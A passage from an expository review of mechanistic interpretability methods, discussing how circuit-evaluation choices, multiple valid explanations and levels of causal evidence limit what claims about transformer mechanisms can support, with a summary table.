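The evaluation method can hide such differences. If a circuit contains only one of a head's outgoing edges, an edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and corrupts the others. A source-level evaluation keeps all of the head's outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. For the core of edges common to all conditions, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. A claim that a circuit identifies particular routes therefore needs an edge-level test.

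#### A case with two real mechanisms

To check that the transfer tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention layers disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the later MLPs disrupted the memorised answers but not copying.

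The researchers then applied their usual procedure to these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and worked almost perfectly in place of one another. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21 percent, close to the 14 percent expected from their size, and adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect clearly separate mechanisms. It may still miss subtler differences in larger models, partly because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once.

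#### How many explanations can fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests of whether they matched a network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's internal space.

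These were not transformers, but the Pythia results show a similar problem on a larger scale. Some of the variation is noise from the search, and some arises because different sets of edges reproduce the behaviour equally well. No one has proven that the models also contain several independent mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. This makes a circuit more stable, but can discard a real route if the search usually finds its duplicate instead.

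### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about mechanisms often go beyond the evidence. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: whether two things occur together, how changing one affects the other on average, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Activation patching belongs to the second level. If changing a set of components changes the output, those components can influence the behaviour. This doesn't show that they are necessary, since other components might do the same job, or that they are the only mechanism.

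According to Joshi and colleagues, calling a component necessary means that the output on a particular prompt would have been different without it. This is easier to test in a transformer than in most systems studied in causal inference, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the component ablated. The average effect across prompts doesn't show whether the component was necessary on any one of them. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on average, the component may matter a little on every prompt, or be indispensable on a third of them and irrelevant on the rest. Even the result for one prompt depends on the replacement value and on whether later components can respond. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test with both noising and denoising.

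Uniqueness is much harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every alternative within a defined class of mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate only because their networks were tiny. For a large model, the evidence usually supports the claim that a circuit explains the behavior, but not that it is the only circuit that does.

In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers don't use in a causal sense, so the figure measures how claims were worded rather than how many findings were mistaken.

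| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A readout or classifier finds the answer in a vector | The information is present there | The model uses it |
| Blocking a route hurts the prediction more than a matched control does | The prediction depends on the route on these prompts, with this replacement | The route is sufficient, or matters on other prompts |
| A circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | These components are sufficient under the tested ablation | The circuit contains every route the model uses |
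| Changing what a route carries changes the answer as predicted | The route can pass on that content and affect the answer | No other route carries it |
| The circuit matches the model even after removing the same parts from both | The circuit includes the important alternatives among those tested | There is only one correct description of the mechanism |
| Removing a circuit hurts its own task more than others | The circuit matters especially for that task | Its components do nothing else |
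| Circuits from different conditions work in place of one another | Their different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms | The model has only one mechanism |
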